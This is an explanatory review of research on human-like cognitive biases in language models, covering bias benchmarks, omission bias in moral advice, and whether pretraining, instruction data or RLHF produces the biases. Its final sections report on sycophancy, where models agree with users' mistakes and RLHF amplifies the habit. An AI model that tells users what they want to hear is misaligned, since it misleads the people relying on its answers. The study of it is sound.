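If information about a text's source helps models, developers could add it to the training data. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) began each document with the name of its website for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the name out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. It scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for ordinary training on 160 billion tokens and 37.8% for ordinary training on 240 billion. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

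The labels also made it possible to steer the finished model. It answered 53.6% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of the message board 4chan, 60.9% when it began with the address of a trivia site, and 54.7% with no address. The model's knowledge was the same each time, but the address affected how much of it the model used in its answers.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced each web address with a meaningless string, and the average score was exactly the same as with real addresses. The benefit therefore came from grouping documents, whatever the groups were called. This makes it less certain that the model had learned that some websites are trustworthy. It may have learned which groups were useful, or it may only have learned a better-organized representation of the corpus, without distinguishing the groups by quality. Gao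 and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

Explicit quality ratings have had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up pretraining but that quality scores, which had only three levels, made no noticeable difference. Fan and colleagues used scores at least ten times finer, and these helped about as much as web addresses. With either kind of label, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without labels on 100 billion. However, the scores are another language model's ratings of how educational a page is, so a clear, well-organised explanation could score highly despite containing a reasoning error.

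Models may learn falsehoods even from documents that carry a direct warning. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on documents that assert false claims, each with a disclaimer at the top. The disclaimers made the models less likely to adopt outlandish falsehoods but had little or no effect on plausible ones. This matters for cognitive biases because they lead people to wrong answers that seem plausible.

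### When careful authors make the same mistake

Clues about who wrote a text help a model avoid an error only if the people who make that error write differently from the people who don't. The table compares two errors in a corpus to which careful and careless authors contribute equally. For each error, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer.

| | Error found mostly in careless texts | Error that careful authors share |
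|---|---|---|
| Careful authors who make it | 10% | 60% |
| Careless authors who make it | 96% | 80% |
| Model's error rate with no sign of the author | 53% | 70% |
| Model's error rate with clear signs of a careful author | 10% | 60% |
| The same, at a temperature near zero | 0% | 100% |

In the first case, recognising the author solves the problem, whereas a majority vote would make it worse because slightly more than half of the texts are wrong. In the second, recognising the author improves the model's answers a little at a temperature of 1, but at a low temperature the model gives only the careful authors' most common answer, which is wrong. A user who asks for a careful expert's reply would then get that mistake, written the way an expert writes.

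The gambler's fallacy probably belongs in the first column, and the less obvious fallacies that Tversky and Kahneman found even among people with statistical training belong in the second. The persona hypothesis implies the same limit, and Joshi and colleagues say a model could not generalise to contexts where it had seen no truthful statements.

A mistaken majority can also lead a model to treat the sources that disagree with it as unreliable. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model would have learned to favour the sources that agreed with the neutral texts even if those texts had been wrong about every person. A coherent error repeated across a corpus could likewise make the few writers who correct it seem unreliable.

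A correct minority view has a better chance of influencing a model if its source is reliable on other subjects. A textbook that agrees with most of the corpus about arithmetic, history and chemistry might keep its influence when it contradicts popular opinion about roulette. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result with 95% reliable tags suggests how this could work, since the tag outweighed the evidence about individual aliases. But the same mechanism would equally help a respected source spread an error, and repetition may outweigh reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting claims in the prompt. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. The experiment tested only text in the prompt, so the balance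 between reputation and repetition may differ in training.

A source that is reliable on one subject can also be unreliable on another. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), drawing on work by Ashkinaze and colleagues, describes this as a core limitation of giving each source a single rating, since reliability depends on the particular claim. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number skews an estimate, is especially difficult. A statistician's good record on probability questions is little evidence of whether anchoring raised one of the statistician's own estimates, and a report containing that estimate would normally look as careful as one without it.

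## Which human biases appear in today's models

A model that has learned both the answer based on the gambler's fallacy and the correct one gives only one of them when a user asks a plain question. Most tests of cognitive bias in language models measure this default answer, often with questions that psychologists wrote for people.

### Early results

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made many of the expected mistakes. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) cites experiments by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz in which GPT-3 responded much as people do on several psychological tasks but reasoned poorly on others. Its answers also changed depending on how the researchers set up the task.

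According to the survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered rationally on tests where GPT-3 had given intuitive, wrong answers. These tests included the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose best-known question is about a bat and a ball. That question was famous long before these models were trained, so a correct answer may show only that the solution was in the model's training data.

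TruthfulQA tests mainly for common misconceptions, not faulty reasoning. It reported in 2021 that the best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and that the largest models were generally the least truthful. We would expect this if larger models were better at predicting what people write, including their misconceptions.

Other early experiments looked at which parts of a story a model passes on. Psychologists study this in people with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it to the next. Five experiments published in 2023 used this method with ChatGPT. Like people, it favoured content that was negative, social, threatening, biologically counterintuitive or in line with gender stereotypes. This preference is not itself a reasoning error, but if people publish the retellings, the favoured content becomes more common in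 later training text.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues' battery is much broader than these early tests. They chose 30 biases that management research often discusses and wrote a pair of questions for each. GPT-4o then adapted each pair to 200 business decisions, such as whether to proceed with a drug trial, and wrote five versions for each decision, making 30,000 tests in total.

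The 20 models ranged from 1 billion to more than 175 billion parameters. Each could reason freely before choosing an answer, and half of the tests listed the options in reverse order. The table shows scores for six of the biases. A positive score means that a model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

| Bias | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Information bias (seeking information that cannot affect the decision) | 0.54 | 0.29 and 0.70 |
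| Anchoring | 0.39 | −0.05 and 0.67 |
| Halo effect (letting one good quality colour the judgement of others) | 0.34 | 0.14 and 0.53 |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more heavily than equal gains) | 0.33 | 0.00 and 0.73 |
| Hindsight bias (seeing an outcome as predictable once it is known) | 0.33 | 0.12 and 0.53 |
| Bandwagon effect (following what most others do) | 0.33 | 0.01 and 0.80 |

If training had cancelled these errors, the averages would be close to zero. Anchoring is especially consistent, with a positive score in 19 of the 20 models. Other biases vary widely between models. For loss aversion, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01.

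Malberg and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's overall bias and its size or general ability. The smallest Llama model was among the least biased, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of the tests, so its low score probably doesn't reflect good judgement. Itzhak and colleagues later used the same tests to study where in training the biases arise.

### Eight biases in 45 models

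Knipper and colleagues tested fewer biases in more models, and they did find that model size had an effect. They wrote 220 scenarios with psychologists, filled in each with 25 sets of details, and presented every version at five levels of detail. The models answered in their own words, and a program matched each reply to one of the possible answers.

The table gives the percentage of biased answers for four of the 45 models. The averages cover all eight biases. The first model in the table had the lowest average of the 45, and the last had the highest.

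| Bias | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 3% | 1% | 14% | 60% |
| Framing | 6% | 19% | 26% | 70% |
| Prospect theory | 19% | 25% | 26% | 59% |
| Anchoring | 28% | 21% | 21% | 44% |
| Representativeness | 28% | 47% | 45% | 57% |
| Average of all eight | 18% | 18% | 26% | 57% |

Confirmation bias is favouring evidence for what one already believes. Representativeness is judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. "Prospect theory" here refers to avoiding a gamble that risks a loss, even when it pays more on average.

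Knipper and colleagues attribute 56% of the improvement from larger model size to the increase from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Gains were smaller beyond that range.

Different scoring methods may partly explain why the two teams disagree about model size. Malberg and colleagues compared answers to two versions of each question, so a model that guesses at random scores about zero on average. Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers. One of their questions describes a room of people who start laughing and asks whether this is good, bad or neither. Only "neither" counts as unbiased, so a model that guesses at random would be scored as biased two-thirds of the time. Small models probably guess more often, which would make them look more biased on this measure.

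More detailed prompts usually reduced bias. On the availability questions, which test whether a vivid example distorts a judgement of risk, biased answers fell from 28% with the least detailed prompts to 13% with a much more detailed one. But the most detailed prompts raised overattribution, the habit of blaming behaviour on character instead of circumstances, from 33% to 46%.

### Confirmation bias when new evidence arrives

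GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to only 1% of Knipper and colleagues' questions about confirmation bias. But newer models have done much worse on tests that require them to commit to an answer and then change it.

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated conversations about imaginary things with made-up names, so that the models could not rely on remembered facts. For example, a model might be told that dorvals normally glim and that Bex is a dorval, then asked whether Bex glims. The correct answer is yes, but it becomes no if a later message adds that Bex is an exception. A program worked out the correct answer at every step.

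Sadhu and colleagues looked at the cases in which a model had just answered yes, and calculated

bias gap = accuracy after supporting evidence − accuracy after contrary evidence

On questions about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time after supporting evidence and 3.5% of the time after contrary evidence, a gap of 94 percentage points. The gap was 67 points for the open model Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning and only 9 points for the largest Gemma 4 model. On questions about whether members of a category inherit its properties, GPT-5.1's gap fell to 25 points.

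The models sometimes failed even when they interpreted the evidence correctly. GPT-5-mini correctly identified that the new message weakened the conclusion in 95% of these cases but gave the right revised answer in only 20%. Extended reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap on rules with exceptions.

These results show that some recent models revise their answers poorly, but it is less certain that confirmation bias is the cause. A model that always repeated its last answer would be right after all the supporting evidence and wrong after all the contrary evidence, so it would have the largest possible gap without weighing any evidence. Sadhu and colleagues did not give the test to people, so nobody knows whether people would make the same mistakes.

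*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested more recent models that could look up information. The confirmation effect varied widely, even among models released within months of each other. It was 43.5 and 42 percentage points in two versions of GPT-5.6, 21 points in the Chinese model GLM-5, and too small to detect in Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The GPT-5.6 models also shifted by 41 to 56 points on two companion measures in the same experiment, while GLM-5 shifted by less than two. The large effect in GPT-5.6 may therefore reflect a more general sensitivity to the prompt.

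### Omission bias in moral advice

Some biases are stronger in models than in people. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) studied omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave 13 moral dilemmas to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some dilemmas came from history or earlier research, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people, and whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule. On nine further problems that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more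 altruistic than people.

A second experiment, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas so that the same decision sometimes required a "yes" and sometimes a "no". The models tended to answer "no" either way, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this tendency. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

A base version of Llama 3.1 showed neither bias, which suggests that fine-tuning caused them. A model could in principle turn a mild human preference into a strong one by always giving the answer most authors favor, but that is probably not what happened here.

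Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested newer models with a larger set of paired dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to put the deer down, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

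Consistent answers would be yes to the first question and no to the second if the deer should die, and the reverse if it should live. Answering no to both means doing nothing each time, even though the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two yeses as action bias. The table shows results for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Consistent |
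|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Omission bias was common but far from universal. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 4.3 leaned towards action, as did GPT-4o, one of the models in Cheung and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues compared two sizes of model in each of three families, and the larger model showed less omission bias every time.

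The percentages overstate how common the bias would be in ordinary moral questions. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs and kept the 218 on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to reason from different moral philosophies, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Across the eight models in their main test, omission bias averaged 30% on the selected pairs, but 17% on pairs drawn at random from the full set.

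Lee and colleagues' design also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because "no" always means doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues' results suggest that models can have both biases. Adding a version in which "yes" means doing nothing would help to separate them. Lee and colleagues also didn't test people, so their study doesn't show whether newer models still exceed the human level of bias.

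### More rational beliefs, more human preferences

Bini and colleagues found that as models advance, their answers to questions about beliefs and questions about preferences change in opposite ways. They tested an older model, a newer small one and a newer large one from each of four families (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). The models answered 16 questions based on classic psychology experiments. Ten were about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and six were about preferences, such as choosing between gambles.

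Larger and newer models gave more rational answers to the belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two of the ten right, the newer but small Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Of the four large, newer models, all but Llama gave mostly rational answers.

On the preference questions, larger and newer models answered more like people and departed more from expected utility. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four.

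The same split appeared in two more realistic tasks. In the first, a model saw 40 values of a random series and had to forecast the next ones. Each value followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, εₜ is a random shock and ρ measures how strongly each value depends on the one before. The forecasts reveal what value of ρ the model has in effect assumed. People typically assume too high a value and expect recent movements to last too long. The small models did the same, while the large ones came close to the true value. In the second task, models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. Here the large models were more human-like, because visually striking features of a chart influenced their investments more. Only half of the 12 models could read charts, so the evidence from these tasks is thinner.

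Bini and colleagues also told models to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility, which made answers to both kinds of question only modestly more rational.

The split fits Bini and colleagues' conjecture that more training data helps models find statistical truths, but a simpler explanation is also possible. Textbooks usually give the correct answer to the classic belief questions, but on the preference questions they often present the majority's choice as what people normally want. A large model that had memorized more of these discussions would give more rational answers to belief questions and more human-like answers to preference questions, even if it reasoned no better.

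Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus differ by only one answer on the six preference questions. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the later tests don't repeat the comparison. Sadhu and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume the trend in beliefs has continued everywhere. GPT-5.1 is much newer than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it almost never withdrew a conclusion when an exception appeared. That task involves logical rules rather than probabilities, and it uses made-up words, so the model can't have remembered the answer.

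### Famous questions

Memorisation can distort bias tests in either direction. A model trained on accounts of the wheel-of-fortune experiment about African countries may give the true figure because it has memorised the explanation. It may also reproduce the published medians of 25 and 45, and so appear anchored when it is only repeating a well-known finding.

Valencia-Clavijo dealt with this by leaving the famous question out of the overall results. The replacements asked about other groups in the United Nations, such as Asian or French-speaking countries, and some used new pairs of anchors that were also 55 points apart, such as 20 and 75. Instead of collecting single answers, Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability pᵢ that a model gave to each whole percentage i from 0 to 100, and from these its expected answer:

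expected answer = Σ i × pᵢ

The expected answer was usually higher after the high anchor, although the size of the shift varied greatly between models. The models were therefore not just recalling one experiment. However, the replacements had the same structure as the original, and the six models were old and small. The largest, Llama 2, had 7 billion parameters. Newer models also showed anchoring in Malberg and colleagues' business decisions, which are less similar to the original experiment.

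### Wording and order

Small changes to a prompt can affect a model's answers as much as the bias under study. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

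The order of options also affects models' answers. In survey-style questions from *CogBias*, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance. When the same models compared two items, 30% to 66% of their choices depended on the order. If the human-like answer always comes first in a test, a model that simply tends to pick the first option will appear to have the human bias. Reversing the order in half of the tests, as Malberg and colleagues did, should cancel most of this effect.

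The order of the questions can affect whether a model shows confirmation bias. In Sadhu and colleagues' test on rules with exceptions, one of the Gemma 4 models showed none, with a bias gap of −0.01. The gap rose to 0.26 when they first asked how the new evidence affected the conclusion and then asked whether the conclusion still held.

Order and label effects make any single score unreliable, but they don't explain every bias. They are a poor explanation for why 19 of 20 models moved towards the anchor, since the labels were the same in both versions and the order varied.

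### Answers that may not be errors

Some tests count reasonable answers as biased. One of Knipper and colleagues' examples offers a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they classify taking the certain 100 as a bias. But under expected utility theory, people can value each extra coin less than the one before, and someone who does so strongly enough can choose the 100 without being inconsistent.

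Another question in the study asks who is more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who has tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or James, who is formally dressed. The intended unbiased answer is that it could be either. But if photographers dress casually more often than other people do, Benjamin's clothing is weak evidence that he is the photographer, and it is correct to say he is more likely to be one. The high rates of representativeness bias in the study may partly reflect questions like this one.

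The answer is even less clear when a model does violate expected utility. A model might advise a client to avoid a gamble described as a gain but accept the same gamble described as a loss. This advice may suit a client who feels losses more strongly than gains, but for a client who cares only about the final sum, it is inconsistent and could lose them money.

Tests with a correct answer avoid this difficulty. Sadhu and colleagues' program determines what follows from the rules, and one of Knipper and colleagues' framing examples also has a clear answer. It compares a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate to one with an 83% success rate. The first has an 89% success rate, so choosing the second is a mistake if the goal is survival.

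### Shifts in the opposite direction

Models' answers usually shift in the same direction as people's, as they would if models simply copied human errors, but there are clear exceptions. On average, the models Malberg and colleagues tested showed the reverse of two human biases: status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

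Two test batteries can find opposite directions for the same bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that all seven of its models showed anchoring in the human direction, and framing and loss aversion in the opposite direction. But Malberg and colleagues found average scores in the human direction for all three biases. The 2026 study used only five questions per bias, so its reversals may depend on the particular questions.

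Shifts in the opposite direction from the human bias are still systematic errors if the added feature should not matter, so they are not evidence that human errors have averaged out. They do suggest that something besides copying the training text also produces bias in models. Anchoring is the bias with the most consistent support, because it appears in the human direction across different question sets and many generations of models.

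### The case for cautious optimism

In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) thinks researchers have been too quick to accuse models of irrationality. He borrows the argument from the study of bounded rationality, which asks how people with limited time and information ought to reason. Some researchers in that field believe psychology has a "bias bias", a tendency to see biases where there are none. They argue that many alleged biases do not exist, are poorly defined or are useful habits.

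Thorstad applies this to three claims about language models: that background knowledge distorts how they reason about "if–then" statements, that they show availability bias when extracting drug interactions from text, and that they show anchoring bias when writing code. Thorstad offers ways to see each behaviour as rational. For code, such a defence might be that programmers who include existing code in a prompt usually want the model to build on it, so staying close to that code is often right.

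*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* also argues that removing all human mental shortcuts from a model could make its decisions worse, because these shortcuts work in many circumstances. It suggests judging each bias by how well it works in practice.

Alaina Talboy and Elizabeth Fuller gave models Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem about choosing between programmes to fight a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. The models, like people, favoured different programmes depending on whether the question described the results as lives saved or as deaths. Thorstad, despite his optimism, accepts this as a real and undesirable framing effect, and argues that defenders of rationality should admit such cases and try to correct them.

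A useful shortcut might explain why a model stays close to a number in the prompt, but it is hard to see how a shortcut would justify GPT-5.1's failure to withdraw conclusions that the stated rules no longer support. Omission bias is also hard to defend when it makes advice contradict itself. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that would advise a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled, but advise against arranging the same surgery if it had not been scheduled. The patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are the same in both cases, so at least one recommendation must be wrong.

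## Where in training the biases come from

A model whose estimates move towards an irrelevant number, as people's do, may have learned this bias, called anchoring, from human writing or in other ways. The pretraining text contains estimates that people made after seeing an anchor, and a model that predicts those estimates well will be anchored too. Fine-tuning adds instruction data, which pairs example requests with good answers, and the people who wrote the answers may have been anchored themselves. Raters may prefer answers close to a number the user mentioned. Chance also plays a part, because the model's starting values and the order of training examples are random.

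The design of the network is another possible source of bias, and it does not depend on human error. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, point to causal masking, which lets a model use only the preceding text when it processes each piece of text. This can make the model sensitive to the order of information, whatever its training text contains.

A bias can also come from a shortcut that the model learns in training. Numbers in the same passage tend to be related, so a report that mentions a budget of $2 million is more likely to go on to mention $1.8 million than $40. Staying close to earlier numbers therefore helps a model predict the next one, and would do so even if every author reasoned perfectly. If someone put an irrelevant number in the prompt, the model's answer would shift toward it, which would look like anchoring.

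### Stronger biases after fine-tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. One test measured the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that pays more on average. The control question offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment multiplies both chances by four, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. Under expected utility theory, this should not change anyone's choice, but many people switch to the certain $3,000.

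They also tested belief bias by comparing arguments about familiar things with arguments about made-up ones. The scores show how much more often a model gave the biased answer in the treatment than in the control.

| Bias | GPT-3 base | GPT-3.5 | T5 base | Flan-T5 | Mistral base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
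| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Every score was higher after fine-tuning, although the change in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant. Results were mixed for another bias, the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better option more attractive.

A low bias score doesn't necessarily mean that a base model reasons well. In the decoy test, GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time, and a model that ignores the content of the options can't show a human bias about them. The base version of Mistral scored 0.03 for the certainty effect, but its score rose to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned model's, when the researchers added a few unrelated choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt. It seems to have already had the bias but shown it only once the examples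 made the format clear. The other base models' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, trying to separate the effects of pretraining, instruction data and chance. They used OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data is public. Fine-tuning had moved the models' belief bias in opposite directions. On valid arguments with believable conclusions, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32, meaning that the fine-tuned OLMo accepted these arguments 32 percentage points less often than equally valid ones about made-up things.

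However, both models' scores rose on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, to 0.39 for T5 and 0.53 for OLMo. A tendency to answer "invalid" more often when an argument was about real things could explain both of OLMo's results, because it would lead OLMo to wrongly reject more valid arguments and correctly reject more invalid ones. OLMo's scores may therefore not reflect belief bias in the human sense.

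To measure the effect of chance, the researchers first fine-tuned each model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the examples. They scored every version on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' tests. Some scores varied widely. OLMo's score for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, was −0.68 with one seed, −0.03 with another and 0.10 with the third, so a single fine-tuning run could have produced a strong reversed bias or almost none. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. Averages over the three seeds were more stable, and their correlation with the scores of the original fine-tuned models was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

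Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data as well as its own, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Using three seeds for each combination produced 12 models. If instruction data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining caused them, the scores should depend mainly on the base model. The table shows average scores for four of the biases.

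| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Illusion of control | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

Belief bias depended on the base model. Its score was negative in all six versions of OLMo and positive in all six versions of T5. Framing and anchoring also changed little with the instruction data. Illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence on events, was higher with Flan in both models, but a single seed accounts for T5's increase.

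To compare the models on all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as coordinates, which they call a bias vector, so that models with similar biases are close together. They grouped the models by base model and, separately, by instruction data, and measured how well separated the groups were. On a scale from −1 to 1, the separation was 0.104 for base models, 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. A clustering algorithm that split the models into two groups, with no information about their training, also reached 0.104. When the researchers used a separate score for each of 6,000 test scenarios, the algorithm's groups matched the base models with two exceptions.

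Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their results show that the base model matters more than the instruction data, but the separation by base model is small (0.104). On average, two models with different base models were only about 12% further apart than two with the same one, and the difference for instruction data was about 4%. Much of the variation between the models must therefore have other causes, including chance.

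The swap may also understate the effect of fine-tuning. To save computing time, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a relatively small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their own version of T5 with Flan scored 0.10 for belief bias on valid arguments, far below the original Flan-T5's 0.50. To address this concern in part, they also tested six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, using either Tulu-2 or a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. These models also grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data.

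### Pretraining is more than text

This study traces much of the cause to pretraining, but it does not show that biased text is responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training objective as well as in training text. OLMo was trained to predict the next piece of text, while T5 was trained to fill in missing passages. T5 also has one part that reads the whole input before another part writes the answer. Any of these differences could have produced different biases. Song and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models inherit biases from errors in human language, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

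Llama 2 and Mistral are a better comparison in this respect because they have similar designs and were both trained to predict the next piece of text. This makes differences in their training text a more likely explanation for their different biases. But neither developer has published its corpus, so outside researchers can't check whether the more biased model was trained on more biased text.

Copying would also not easily explain reversed biases, such as those in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

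### Misleading hints

Other recent work attributes more of the bias to fine-tuning. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. The cue might be a user's remark that C is probably the answer, an irrelevant fact, or worked examples with wrong answers. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the cue switched to the wrong answer the cue pointed to.

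In four of the five model families, the base model almost never switched. The base version of Llama 3.1 switched 11 times and the fine-tuned version about 5,950 times. These counts partly depend on how many questions each version could answer without the cue, but a comparison that adjusts for this gave a similar result. The base version of OLMo 2 switched on 5.3% of the questions it had answered correctly, and the version fine-tuned on example answers switched on 57.7%. Most of the increase therefore came before any training on human preferences.

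Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs of the biases in the base models' internal activity. They found a clear trace only for answers suggested by the user. For the other cues, they could not easily distinguish the effect of the cue from differences between the questions.

Qwen2.5 was the exception, as its base model switched more often (5,580 times) than its fine-tuned version. Its developers had used earlier fine-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may have contributed, though they could not test it. If they are right, a bias one model acquires in fine-tuning can reach the next model through its pretraining text, which makes the distinction between the two stages less clear.

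These results are compatible with the cross-tuning study because the two studies make different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with their own base models, whereas Itzhak and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other. Fine-tuning may make a model's answers depend more on what the prompt contains, while pretraining influences how the model uses that content. The behaviour of Mistral's base model on the certainty questions fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly. Gupta and colleagues made the models answer with a single letter, so their findings may not apply when a model can reason first.

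### What raters reward

After training a language model on example answers, developers often show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters tend to favour answers that contain a particular error, the reward model can learn to score those answers higher.

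Agreement with the user is the best-studied example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that five AI assistants consistently showed sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model might agree with a gambler that black is due, even if it gives a student the correct probability.

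The preference for agreement is weaker than this account might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in three collections of human ratings, and subtracted how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries.

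Much of this preference was appropriate because many of the users' claims were correct. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in the first two datasets. The datasets differed most when users were wrong. On invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters' bias therefore depends on who they are and what developers ask them to judge.

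### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Even a weak preference can have a large effect, because training on the reward can amplify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process. If the model gives answer y a probability of p(y) before this training and the answer's reward is r(y), the new probability is proportional to

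p(y) × e^(β r(y))

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the usual reward model, if raters choose one answer over another with probability w, the difference between their rewards is ln(w / (1 − w)). When there are only two answers, one agreeing with the user's mistake and one correcting it, training therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by

(w / (1 − w))^β

Suppose the model initially agrees with the mistake 30% of the time and raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons. The model then agrees 34% of the time at β = 1, 54% at β = 5 and 76% at β = 10. A nearly even split among raters can therefore produce a model that usually agrees. A low sampling temperature similarly exaggerates small differences between authors.

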